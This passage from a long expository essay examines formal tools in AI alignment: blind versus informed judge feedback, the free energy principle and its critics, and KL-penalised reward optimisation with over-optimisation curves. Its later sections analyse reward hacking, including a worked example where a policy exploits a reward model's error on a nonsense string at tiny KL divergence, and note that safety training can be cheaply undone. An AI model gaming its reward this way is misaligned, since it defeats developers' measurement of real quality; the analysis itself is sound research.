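| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
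| Exact report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first task, which involved 1,664 constraints such as a required length or format, the blind judge didn't see any of the instructions. Models revising from its reports fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and edits made for other reasons broke the other 146. In a separate test on 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell in each of three rounds, from 85 percent to 73, 71 and then 68.

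Most real judges face a less strict condition than this, since they usually see the user's request. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the judge saw the request but not the constraints, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. A blind judge from another model family also did harm. But the arithmetic results show that the judge isn't to blame for everything, because simply telling a model to revise did more damage there than the blind judge's reports. The models changed many solutions that were already right.

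Channel capacity was a poor guide to which reports helped. A score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.32 bits, and it raised the share of constraints met by 3.6 percentage points. A list of the constraints that the judge thought had failed can carry more, but it raised the share by only 1.3 points. Free-text comments raised it by 5.9 points, the same as an instruction to revise with no report, and the checker's exact list of failures raised it by 7.4. Among the three kinds of report that named faults, the more accurate ones helped more. The checker wrongly flagged about 1 percent of satisfied constraints, the free-text comments 52 percent and the judge's list 61 percent. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Ashby's capacity bound is necessary but far from sufficient. This is consistent with Shannon's theory, in which a channel's capacity does not depend on whether the messages are true.

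Before the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions made up of 83 clauses, with thresholds for success. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check the dates. They tested 81 of the clauses, and 32 met their threshold. The result was in the predicted direction for 50, showed no effect for 13 and went the opposite way for 18. The successes were mostly broad contrasts, such as informed judges doing better than blind ones. The predictions that used information theory to forecast results on individual items did badly. Four of them required rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.30, but the measured correlations were between −0.10 and 0.02. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their findings rest on the measurements and not on Ashby's framework.

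These failures don't count against Ashby's law, because it is a theorem and no experiment can refute it. The experiments can test whether a shortage of variety limits a judge, but they do so only indirectly. In their "requisite variety" test, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge none, 63 percent or all of the constraints, and the share of constraints met changed by −12.0, +4.2 and +4.8 percentage points respectively. This varied the judge's information, not the number of responses available to it. One could test the number of responses by showing the judge everything, limiting how many different corrections it could send, and checking whether performance stopped improving once it had a correction for each kind of fault.

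## Ask what the formalism rules out: the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle. As with Ashby's law, readers have to separate the mathematics from the claims people attach to it. This is harder with the free energy principle because "free energy" can mean a statistical method, a theory of how brains work, or a statement about nearly everything that lasts. A reader can tell which of these an argument relies on by asking what observation would count against it.

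### Variational free energy

Suppose a cat owner thinks the cat is equally likely to have spent the night indoors or outdoors. If it was indoors, the food bowl is empty by morning with probability 0.9. If it was outdoors, the probability is 0.2, because a neighbour's cat sometimes gets in. This morning the bowl is empty. The probability of that was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the surprise is −ln 0.55, or 0.598 nats. Bayes's rule now gives a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 0.818, that the cat was indoors. This updated belief is the true posterior.

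Both results depend on the 0.55, which adds up every way the bowl could have come to be empty. That is easy with two possible causes and often impossible with millions of combinations of causes. Variational free energy gets round the sum. Write o for the observation, y for its hidden cause and q(y) for the current belief about the cause:

F = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y, o)]

Here p(y, o) is the prior probability of a cause times the probability of the observation given that cause, which is 0.45 for indoors and 0.10 for outdoors. Since p(y, o) also equals p(o) times p(y|o), the logarithm splits in two:

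F = −ln p(o) + D(q(y)‖p(y|o))

The first term is the surprise and the second is the KL divergence from the belief to the true posterior. The divergence is never negative, so F is never below the surprise.

If the owner keeps the belief at 0.5, the divergence is 0.260 and F is 0.857. Moving the belief to 0.7 lowers F to 0.639, and moving it to 0.818 lowers F to 0.598, where the divergence is zero. A program can therefore look for a good belief by adjusting q until F stops falling, without calculating the 0.55. Changing the belief can't lower F below 0.598, because the bowl is still empty.

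The name comes from rearranging the same formula as an average of −ln p(y, o) minus the entropy of q, which has the form of energy minus temperature times entropy with the temperature set to 1. For the updated belief this is 1.072 − 0.474. Nothing in the kitchen needs to be warm for this to hold. Spector and Graham (2022) argue that free energy is powerful in physics because a few bulk quantities, such as temperature, characterise a system whose particles move as if at random, and that the principle for brains points to no such quantities. Machine-learning researchers use the same F with its sign reversed, as *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) notes, and call it the evidence lower bound. (In Bayesian learning theory, "free energy" is the surprise of a whole data set under a model.)

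### A method, a theory of brains and a principle

The algebra above is a method. It can't be false, though a program that uses it can still end up with a poor belief.

Predictive processing and active inference are theories that can be false. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on mainly the errors. Active inference adds that the same machinery controls action. On this account, someone who reaches for a cup first predicts holding it, and their muscles then make the prediction true, which removes the error. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI safety researcher, is a harsh critic of Friston's principle. But in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he accepts that approximate Bayesian inference in the cortex is a substantive hypothesis, and he thinks something like it is probably true.

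Friston's much broader principle holds that any system that persists and keeps a certain kind of boundary can be described as minimising variational free energy, as if its insides were inferring what lies outside. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff trace how its proponents moved from a unified theory of brain function to an account of how all organisms resist disorder. Evidence for the method or the theories doesn't automatically support the principle; for example, a variational program's success at recognising handwriting isn't evidence of how a bacterium stays alive.

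### Markov blankets

The boundary in the principle is a Markov blanket, a term from the study of causal networks. The Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else irrelevant to it. Suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off a house alarm. The blanket of "burglary" is the alarm and the earthquake. Someone who knows that the alarm is ringing and that there was no earthquake learns nothing more about whether there was a burglary from a neighbour who also heard the alarm.

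A blanket in this original sense need not be a physical boundary, since the burglary's blanket includes the earthquake. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that Friston's followers slip from using the blanket as a statistical tool to treating it as a real boundary between an organism and the world. They call the statistical tool a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the real boundary a Friston blanket. A modeller can draw a Pearl blanket round any variable in a diagram, but a cell has a Friston blanket only if it really has such a boundary.

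Friston's argument divides the world into external states, sensory states, active states and internal states. For a cell, the sensory and active states might be those of its membrane. It then goes through these steps:

1. The system settles into a steady state, in which the probabilities of its various conditions no longer change. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that a living system needs a constant supply of energy to stay in such a state.
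2. Once the sensory and active states are known, the internal and external states are independent. This is the blanket condition.
3. Each condition of the blanket then has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If these can be paired up, the internal state can stand for an estimate of the external one.
4. On average, the system moves towards its more probable states. With further assumptions about the flow, one can describe this movement as lowering the free energy of the estimate.

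### What the principle excludes

In this argument, surprise depends on the probabilities of the system's own steady state, so cigarettes are unsurprising to a daily smoker and very surprising to someone who never smokes. Both minimise surprise by carrying on as usual. If the smoker quits for good, a modeller can describe the new habits with a new steady state. The principle is consistent with all three patterns, so a doctor can't use it to predict which one a patient will follow.

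Defenders of the free energy principle concede much of this. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, write that the approach formalises the truism that systems do, on average, what they do on average. They hold that the principle has no empirical content, so trying to falsify it would be like trying to falsify calculus. In their view, only specific models derived from it can be wrong.

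Byrnes calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology". As with Ashby's law, that alone is no objection, and Byrnes doesn't treat it as one. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry of the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is also a tautology in this sense, but physicists need it, because those who try to avoid it end up repeating its proof. Byrnes objects that nobody needs the free energy principle in that way, because anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, and in Byrnes's experience always more simply.

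One of Byrnes's examples is a heater that comes on only when two thermostats both call for heat. If they are set to 19 and 21 degrees, anyone who thinks of them as switches can see that the heater runs only below 19. Someone who thinks of them as predicting a constant temperature must first work out what the pair jointly predicts. Byrnes also worries that the word "prediction" loses its meaning if it covers both a thermostat and a computer that forecasts the weather.

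In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov answers each point. Leventov argues that control theory suits devices that engineers have designed part by part, but is a very incomplete guide to brains and trained networks, which nobody designed that way. Leventov also argues that a general vocabulary for agents would be valuable in alignment because we don't know what architecture the first very capable AI will have. That is a fair reason to want one, but a description that fits every architecture gives no reason to expect one architecture to behave differently from another until someone adds a model of each.

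Ramstead and colleagues make the same point about models in general. They write that results depend mostly on the particular model of a system, and that when the results are wrong, the mistake usually lies in the application. They still call the free energy description the optimal model of a system given what the modeller knows. Whether a bridge stands or falls isn't evidence for or against calculus. Similarly, successful models can't count as evidence for the free energy principle if failed ones don't count against it.

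### A boundary without a blanket

The premises do have empirical content. A particular organism either has a Markov blanket or doesn't, and Friston's early argument took it for granted that a boundary through which all influence passes would provide one. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that it need not. Their counterexample has one external quantity e, a sensor s, an actuator a and one internal quantity i, which change like this:

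de/dt = −e − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise
ds/dt = −⅔e − s − ⅔a + noise
da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔i + noise
di/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − i + noise

The four noises are independent and equally strong. The external quantity doesn't appear in the equation for the internal one, or the internal quantity in the equation for the external one, so the two affect each other only through s and a. Over time the system settles into a bell-shaped distribution. The inverse of its covariance matrix, multiplied by 255 to clear the fractions, is:

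| | e | s | a | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 236 | 127 | 93 | −36 |
| s | 127 | 274 | 206 | 93 |
| a | 93 | 206 | 274 | 127 |
| i | −36 | 93 | 127 | 236 |

For a distribution of this kind, e and i are independent given s and a only if the entry linking them is zero. Here it is −36. Dividing by 236 and reversing the sign gives a correlation of about 0.15 between the inside and the outside even when the states of the sensor and the actuator are known exactly, so the system has no Markov blanket even though it has the boundary.

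This is because the observer knows only the boundary's present state, while the inside and the outside are both still affected by its past states. Suppose two people who never meet read the same noticeboard, which shows a new random message each day. Their memories aren't independent even if you know today's message, because both people also remember yesterday's.

Conversely, Biehl and colleagues give another system in which the blanket condition holds although the inside and outside act on each other directly. They also show that even when a system has both the boundary and the blanket, the belief that Friston's original argument assigns to the internal states may not exist, or may be arbitrarily far from the true posterior. Letting the belief also depend on the sensory and active states makes the result hold, but only trivially, because one can then define the belief to be the posterior.

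Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, adds a condition that rules out certain circulating flows between inside and outside. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, checked how often such conditions hold in the simplest systems that could meet them, which are linear and weakly coupled. The conditions hold only for a very narrow range of settings, where perceiving and acting are symmetrical in a way that would be highly unusual for an animal.

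Aguilera and colleagues also criticise the step from average movement to behaviour. A swinging pendulum passes its lowest point moving left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero, even though it never stops there. To tell which way it is moving, one has to know where it was a moment ago, and the average leaves that out. They show that, similarly, a system's average direction of movement for a given state of its blanket can be a poor guide to what it does on any one occasion.

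Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that these derivations are largely correct and that the version of the principle they address is inappropriate for certain simple systems. Sakthivadivel conjectures that a version based on whole paths, instead of momentary states, would restore the principle's power. Leventov also warns against judging the principle by work from before 2022. A path keeps the history that the pendulum example leaves out. But the new version has its own conditions, and anyone applying it to a brain still has to show that the brain meets them.

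The claim that all living things minimise free energy seems to have two readings. It could mean that living things minimise free energy whenever the premises hold, which is a theorem, at least once the gaps in the proof are closed. Or it could mean that the premises do hold for all living things, which is a large empirical claim, and the results for linear systems count against it.

### "As if"

A 2025 preprint, *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, attacks the free energy principle much more broadly. It calls the principle unscientific, describes active inference as feedback control under a new name, and claims that the principle has never produced a novel, testable prediction about brains or behaviour that wasn't fitted after the fact. It urges scientists to abandon the framework immediately.

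Friston came closest to answering in *The Physics of 'As If'*, a reply to a different critic, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, whose book *The Idealized Mind* appeared the same year. Friston explains that the brain behaves "as if" it were inferring the causes of its sensations, where "as if" means a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and Friston argues that this description is exact at that scale, though someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. On this view, inference is an exact description of neural activity at a suitable scale.

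Kirchhoff replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that the exactness depends on idealised conditions. Under Galileo's law of equal heights, a ball released into a U-shaped channel rises to the height it started from, whatever the channel's shape. Real balls fall short because of friction. Kirchhoff thinks the free energy principle is valid in the same way, and that the comparison reflects well on it.

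But Galileo's law does rule things out. The smoother the channel, the closer the ball should come to its original height, and if it didn't, that would be evidence against the law. The free energy principle would be testable in the same way if someone measured how far a brain departs from the ideal conditions and used that to predict how far its behaviour departs from inference. Neither Friston's reply nor Kirchhoff's offers such a measure.

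The *Pseudo-Theory* preprint makes a good case against the free energy principle as an explanation of behaviour, but it goes too far when it treats active inference the same way. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports a milder complaint, that active inference can't be tested because its predictions don't differ enough from those of other theories. This is a reason to look for cases where the predictions do differ, and researchers have found some.

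### Active inference against plainer alternatives

An active inference agent chooses actions by their expected free energy. An abstract for a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS splits this quantity into a pragmatic part, which concerns getting preferred outcomes, and an epistemic part, which concerns gaining information. A simple form is

G = −E[ln p(outcome)] − expected information gain

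where p encodes the agent's preferences as if they were expectations, and the agent picks the action with the lowest G.

Suppose an animal prefers food, with p set to 0.9 for food and 0.1 for none. Two levers each deliver food half the time, and one of them also lights a lamp that shows which of two doors leads to a larger store. The pragmatic part of G is 1.204 nats for both levers. If the doors are equally likely, learning which is right is worth 0.693 nats. This lowers G to 0.511 for the lever with the lamp, so the animal presses it. An agent that cared only about the next piece of food would be indifferent, but one that maximised food over the whole day would also press that lever, because it could use the information to reach the larger store later. Watching the animal press the lever doesn't show whether it is minimising G or maximising food over the day.

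The developer VERSES, with which Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel have listed affiliations, compared agents directly in 2025. Its active inference agent, AXIOM, and DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent from Google DeepMind, each played ten simple video games with a limit of 10,000 steps per game. AXIOM had an average normalised score of 0.77 and DreamerV3 had 0.48. VERSES also reports that AXIOM needed 3,175 steps to become competent and DreamerV3 needed 24,207. (The second number is above the limit, so it can't come from the capped games alone.)

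This is a success for the agent, and the result could have gone the other way. It is weaker evidence for active inference, because the two agents differ in much more than their objectives. AXIOM represents a game as a set of objects that move and collide, which suits these games well, whereas DreamerV3 has to learn these patterns from pixels. A cleaner test would give both agents the same model of objects and have one choose actions by expected free energy and the other by expected reward.

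Minimising expected free energy can also make an agent worse. Champion and colleagues (2024) found in *Deconstructing deep active inference* that an agent built on deep neural networks to do this failed to explore its environment. It stuck to a single action, which kept a KL divergence in the objective small. In some circumstances, the term meant to reward gaining information led the agent to lose it. Champion and colleagues consider the right form of that term an open question.

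In Leventov's best example, from 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultures of human and rodent neurons to a simulated game of *Pong*, where the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. Unlike controls, the cultures showed signs of learning within five minutes. The design was based on active inference, which implies that the neurons should act to avoid unpredictable input. But the results might also be explained by the unpredictable signal disrupting whatever activity came before it, so that activity leading to hits survives. To separate these explanations, one could follow misses with a signal that is just as disruptive but always the same.

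*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) shows how a modeller can commit to a test in advance. It predicts that an instruction to reason will make performance worse when it is unclear how reliable the available information is. The prediction fails if the data give more than a 95 percent probability that the instruction doesn't hurt performance, or if the instruction clearly hurts but the drop is below three percentage points. A drop of three to six points is inconclusive. If the prediction fails, the model of decision-making behind it is wrong, but the failure wouldn't count against the free energy principle itself.

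Leventov treats active inference as only inspired by the principle, because the principle concerns beliefs about the present, while an agent also needs beliefs about a future it prefers. This concession matters for alignment, where the question is usually which future an agent prefers.

### Kulveit on agency and human values

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit has used active inference to think about both human values and language models. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told Filan that an active inference system would, by default, just make its surroundings more predictable. The cat owner shows how odd this can be. A full bowl in the morning has a surprise of −ln 0.45, or 0.799 nats, and tipping the food away lowers the surprise to 0.598.

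To get sensible behaviour, theorists add "fixed priors", expectations that evolution has set and experience can't revise. Suppose an animal expects to be warm with probability 0.99. Being cold then has a surprise of 4.6 nats. If the animal could learn to expect cold half the time, that surprise would fall to 0.69 nats, though the animal would be no warmer. If it can't revise the expectation, it has to find shelter to lower its surprise. Mathematically, either change would work. Theorists have to add the number 0.99, the choice of warmth and the ban on revision, and these additions are the model's entire account of what the animal values.

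Kulveit guesses that evolution connected a general prediction system to older circuits that regulate things like temperature and hunger, and that people learn more specific goals from there. For example, someone who always wears a jacket in cold weather comes to expect to be wearing one, and that expectation works as a goal. If this guess is right, an AI that tries to infer people's values from their behaviour can't neatly separate what they want from what they expect.

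This adds a claim about how brains are built, from which Kulveit draws the testable prediction that people should have some trouble telling wishes from expectations. For example, someone who hopes to meet a friend should more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. Kulveit thinks this could explain many known biases. Wishful thinking is common, but people also commonly expect what they dread. Byrnes argues more generally that people can want something without expecting it, as most lottery ticket buyers do, and finds this hard to reconcile with active inference. A useful test would require predicting in advance when hope should distort a judgement and when fear should.

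Kulveit and coauthors argue that a language model trained only to predict text resembles an active inference system that perceives but hardly acts. Its answers do change the world, but the effects return to its training slowly, mostly through text that people post online. They predict that as this feedback loop tightens, models will become more like agents and better at recognising their own place in the world, because a system can locate itself most easily by acting and observing the effects.

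The formula for F does not imply that a predictor will become an agent. That conclusion requires a further assumption about what training does when a model's outputs affect its later inputs. The prediction is still worth testing, but ordinary reinforcement learning theory also predicts that a model will become more goal-directed when training depends on the results of its actions. Kulveit also expected models from other companies to identify themselves as ChatGPT. Many did, but any good predictor of internet text would make that mistake.

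Filan doubted that the later stages of training give a model anything like fixed priors, since people can undo a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit agreed that the mechanism is quite different, because human priors are there from the start and shape everything learned afterwards.

### Entropy as a source of motivation

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, makes the bolder claim that today's digital AI systems can't have values at all, and so can't be deeply aligned. Kiefer argues that living things are driven by a tendency to maximise entropy within constraints, and that their physical fluctuations are part of their thinking. Because digital computers suppress such fluctuations, Kiefer concludes that a program running on one has no motivation of its own, which makes it prone to reward hacking (getting a high score in ways its designers didn't intend).

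Kiefer supports the link between free energy and entropy with a short derivation in which the universe as a whole is the agent. If Q is the present distribution over states and P the equilibrium distribution, then

F = E_Q[−ln P] − H(Q)

If P is uniform, the first term is the same for every Q, so minimising F is the same as maximising the entropy of Q. With four states, the first term is always 1.386 nats. F falls from 1.386 nats, when Q puts all its probability on one state, to 0 when Q makes all four equally likely.

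The algebra is right, but an animal with preferences doesn't have a uniform P. Suppose P gives one state a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. Starting from an even spread, the agent lowers F from 0.43 to 0 by moving to P, and its entropy falls from 1.386 to 0.940. Minimising free energy can therefore reduce entropy, almost to zero if the preferences are strong enough. "Constrained entropy maximisation" is an accurate name for the calculation, but the constraints determine how varied the behaviour is.

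The claim about hardware is also an addition. F depends only on probabilities, so it has the same value whether the randomness comes from heat in a circuit or from a good random number generator. Kiefer acknowledges this, writing that the idea concerns physics and not just the form of an objective, and that a generator based on physical noise would be only a first step. One could test the prediction about reward hacking by giving a digital agent and an agent on noisy analogue hardware the same task and the same flawed reward. Kiefer notes that people also hack their rewards, for instance with drugs, so the theory needs to predict a difference in the frequency or kind of reward hacking.

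Kiefer's own conclusion limits the theory's use for alignment in the ordinary sense. By this account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Kiefer doesn't think this refutes the theory, but accepts that agreement on any specific goal also depends on things the theory barely addresses, such as culture and what an agent has learned.

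## Derive a number and measure it: KL divergence and over-optimised rewards

The mathematics in Kiefer's theory also has a more modest use in training language models. Unlike the theory, which doesn't give a number for how often a system should hack its reward, this use does give numbers, and researchers have measured several of them.

To train a reward model, developers collect a limited set of comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the scores are least reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

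J(π) = E[r] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the original policy (the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers), π is the new policy, r is the reward model's average score for the new policy's answers, and D is the KL divergence between the two policies. The developer chooses β, and a large β keeps the new policy close to the original.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

One can write down the policy that maximises J without searching for it. Define

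π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers y, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we put this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference.

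Suppose the original model gives a cautious answer with probability 0.9 and a bold one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the bold answer's weight is 0.1 × e² = 0.739, Z is 1.639, and the best policy gives the bold answer with probability 0.451. The average reward is then 0.451, the divergence is 0.408 nats, and J is 0.247, which equals β ln Z. J would be lower if the policy gave the bold answer with probability 0.3 (J = 0.223) or 0.7 (J = 0.184).

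Physicists know π* as the Gibbs distribution, in which a system at temperature T is in a given state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). The negative of the reward corresponds to the energy, β to kT, and −β ln Z to the free energy. The original policy corresponds to the number of microscopic states at each energy. The exact counterpart of the chain molecule with one folded shape and a thousand unfolded ones is a model with 1,001 originally equally likely answers, one of which scores r points higher than the rest. π* gives that answer more than half of the probability once r is above 6.9β.

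Every term in this match has a counterpart, and the identity is exact. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π₀ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies this reading to alignment. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. But that evidence is only the reward model's score, and the identity holds whether or not the score is right. If the bold answer is false and the reward model overrates it, its probability still rises from 0.1 to 0.451.

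An answer that the reward model overrates by one point gets e^(1/β) times the weight it should have, which is 7.4 times at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why weak penalties (small β) lead to reward hacking. It also proves that averaging many reward models removes the problem if their errors average out to zero, which they don't when all the models share an error.

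### Predicting the gain before training

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derived how much the average reward rises at the optimum:

gain = β [D(π*‖π₀) + D(π₀‖π*)]

In the example this is 0.5 × (0.408 + 0.294) = 0.351, the rise from 0.1 to 0.451. One can estimate the gain before training from the original model's answers alone, typically with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, and then compare it with the gain training achieves. On two tasks, summarising posts and giving safe replies, two common reinforcement learning methods (PPO and GRPO) achieved only a fraction of the possible gain at the same divergence. π* therefore poorly describes what these methods produce, even though it is their target.

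Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their formula disproves an older rule, that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. It does disprove it as a general rule. But if the original model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the rule holds exactly at the optimum. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(r/β) slides it up by σ²/β without changing its width, and the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so

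gain = σ√(2D)

When rewards follow a bell curve, two nats of KL divergence can raise the average score by two standard deviations, and eight nats can raise it by four. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no policy can gain more for the same divergence.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the score without any further training, by drawing n answers to a prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. To work out the divergence, give each answer a rank v between 0 and 1, the share of the original model's answers that score lower. For a single draw, v is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of n draws ranks below v only if all n do, which has probability vⁿ, so its density is nvⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density. The average of ln v for the best of n draws is −1/n, which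 gives

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It doesn't depend on the size of the scores, because only their order affects which answer is chosen.

Researchers used this formula for years as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation ignores the chance of drawing the same answer twice. Suppose a model says yes or no with equal probability and the reward model prefers yes. The best of 16 draws is yes unless all 16 are no, so the policy almost always says yes, and its divergence from the original model is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats and keeps growing with n, even though the policy can barely change further.

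Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For a long essay, δ might be one in a million, so the error at n = 16 would be below 0.0005 nats. For multiple-choice questions, the formula can be badly wrong. But it never understates the divergence, so it still gives an upper bound on how far the policy has moved. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it this way.

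### The over-optimisation curves

Researchers have to measure whether higher-scoring answers are better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work starts from. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the pairs and optimised language models against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

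With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

| Method | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | R = d(a − b d) |
| Reinforcement learning | R = d(a − b ln d) |

Gao and colleagues chose both curves by trying various forms and keeping the ones that worked best, rather than deriving them. They also fitted a and b, which depend on things like the size of the proxy. But the form of each curve also determines where the improvement disappears, which nobody chose. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the d of its peak, or four times the divergence, so if the gold reward is highest at 2 nats, the improvement should be gone by 8 nats. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e² times the divergence of its peak, or about 7.4 times.

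Gao and colleagues gave the best-of-n curve a fair test. They chose its form after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They are less sure of the reinforcement learning curve near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

They did derive what random error in the proxy should do. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

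Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. On this model the gold reward should always rise along with the proxy's score, only more slowly. The measured gold reward fell, so random noise can't be the whole explanation. Here a derivation was useful because its prediction failed. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

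"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against comparing methods by their KL divergence. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward. A model can change its wording a lot, which raises the divergence, without becoming better or worse.

In their experiment, the KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but not the gold reward. Its effect was like stopping training earlier, although they caution that this may depend on the settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model. The two results are compatible because the later paper compared finished models, and the one trained without a penalty had moved much further from the original. With a "pessimistic" reward model, built not to overrate unfamiliar answers, training worked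 better without the penalty.

### Newer tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning curve on methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, did about as well, and that is the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. The rise and fall appeared in this new setting too, but the two formulas fitted the data too similarly to choose between them.

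No single curve can hold for every proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns for the true reward as optimisation gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case without a downturn. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n using it never makes the answers worse on average.

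Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues derived one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the best one can do is to pick the best of about 2pM candidates. For rewards that follow a bell curve, this limits the gain to

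σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

however large the divergence.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew in line with √(ln M), and the fit accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation. This growth is slow, since √(ln M) rises by only 40 percent over that 500-fold range of data. The exact form is less certain, because plain ln M fit almost as well in the main experiment, accounting for 99.0 percent of the variation compared with 99.2 percent for the square root. Growth in proportion to M accounted for only 57 percent. The gold rewards they inspected were also somewhat skewed, so the bell curve is an approximation.

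This theorem doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average, though the gain levels off. The true reward falls only if the proxy rates some answers higher than its data justify. An experiment in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports this. With ordinary best-of-n, performance showed the usual rise and fall as n grew, but it kept improving when the score included a deduction for unusual answers.

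### When a small divergence hides a large change

Developers often treat KL divergence as a safety margin, assuming that a model close to the original can't exploit the reward model's errors much. This is right if the errors have a known limit. If they span a range of w points, Pinsker's inequality limits the shift in the average error to at most w√(D/2) for a divergence of D nats. At 0.02 nats, the shift is at most a tenth of the range. At 2 nats, the bound equals the whole range, so it is useless from there on.

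The margin can fail completely if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the original model produces a certain string of nonsense with probability 10⁻¹², and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000,000. A new policy produces the string with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is about

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) = 0.001 × 20.7 ≈ 0.02 nats

and the average reward rises by 1,000, although no answer has improved. A stricter penalty doesn't help. For 0.02 nats to cost more than 1,000 points of reward, β would have to be about 50,000. At that setting, an answer that is one point better than another would gain only 0.002 percent in relative probability, so the model would learn almost nothing from ordinary rewards.

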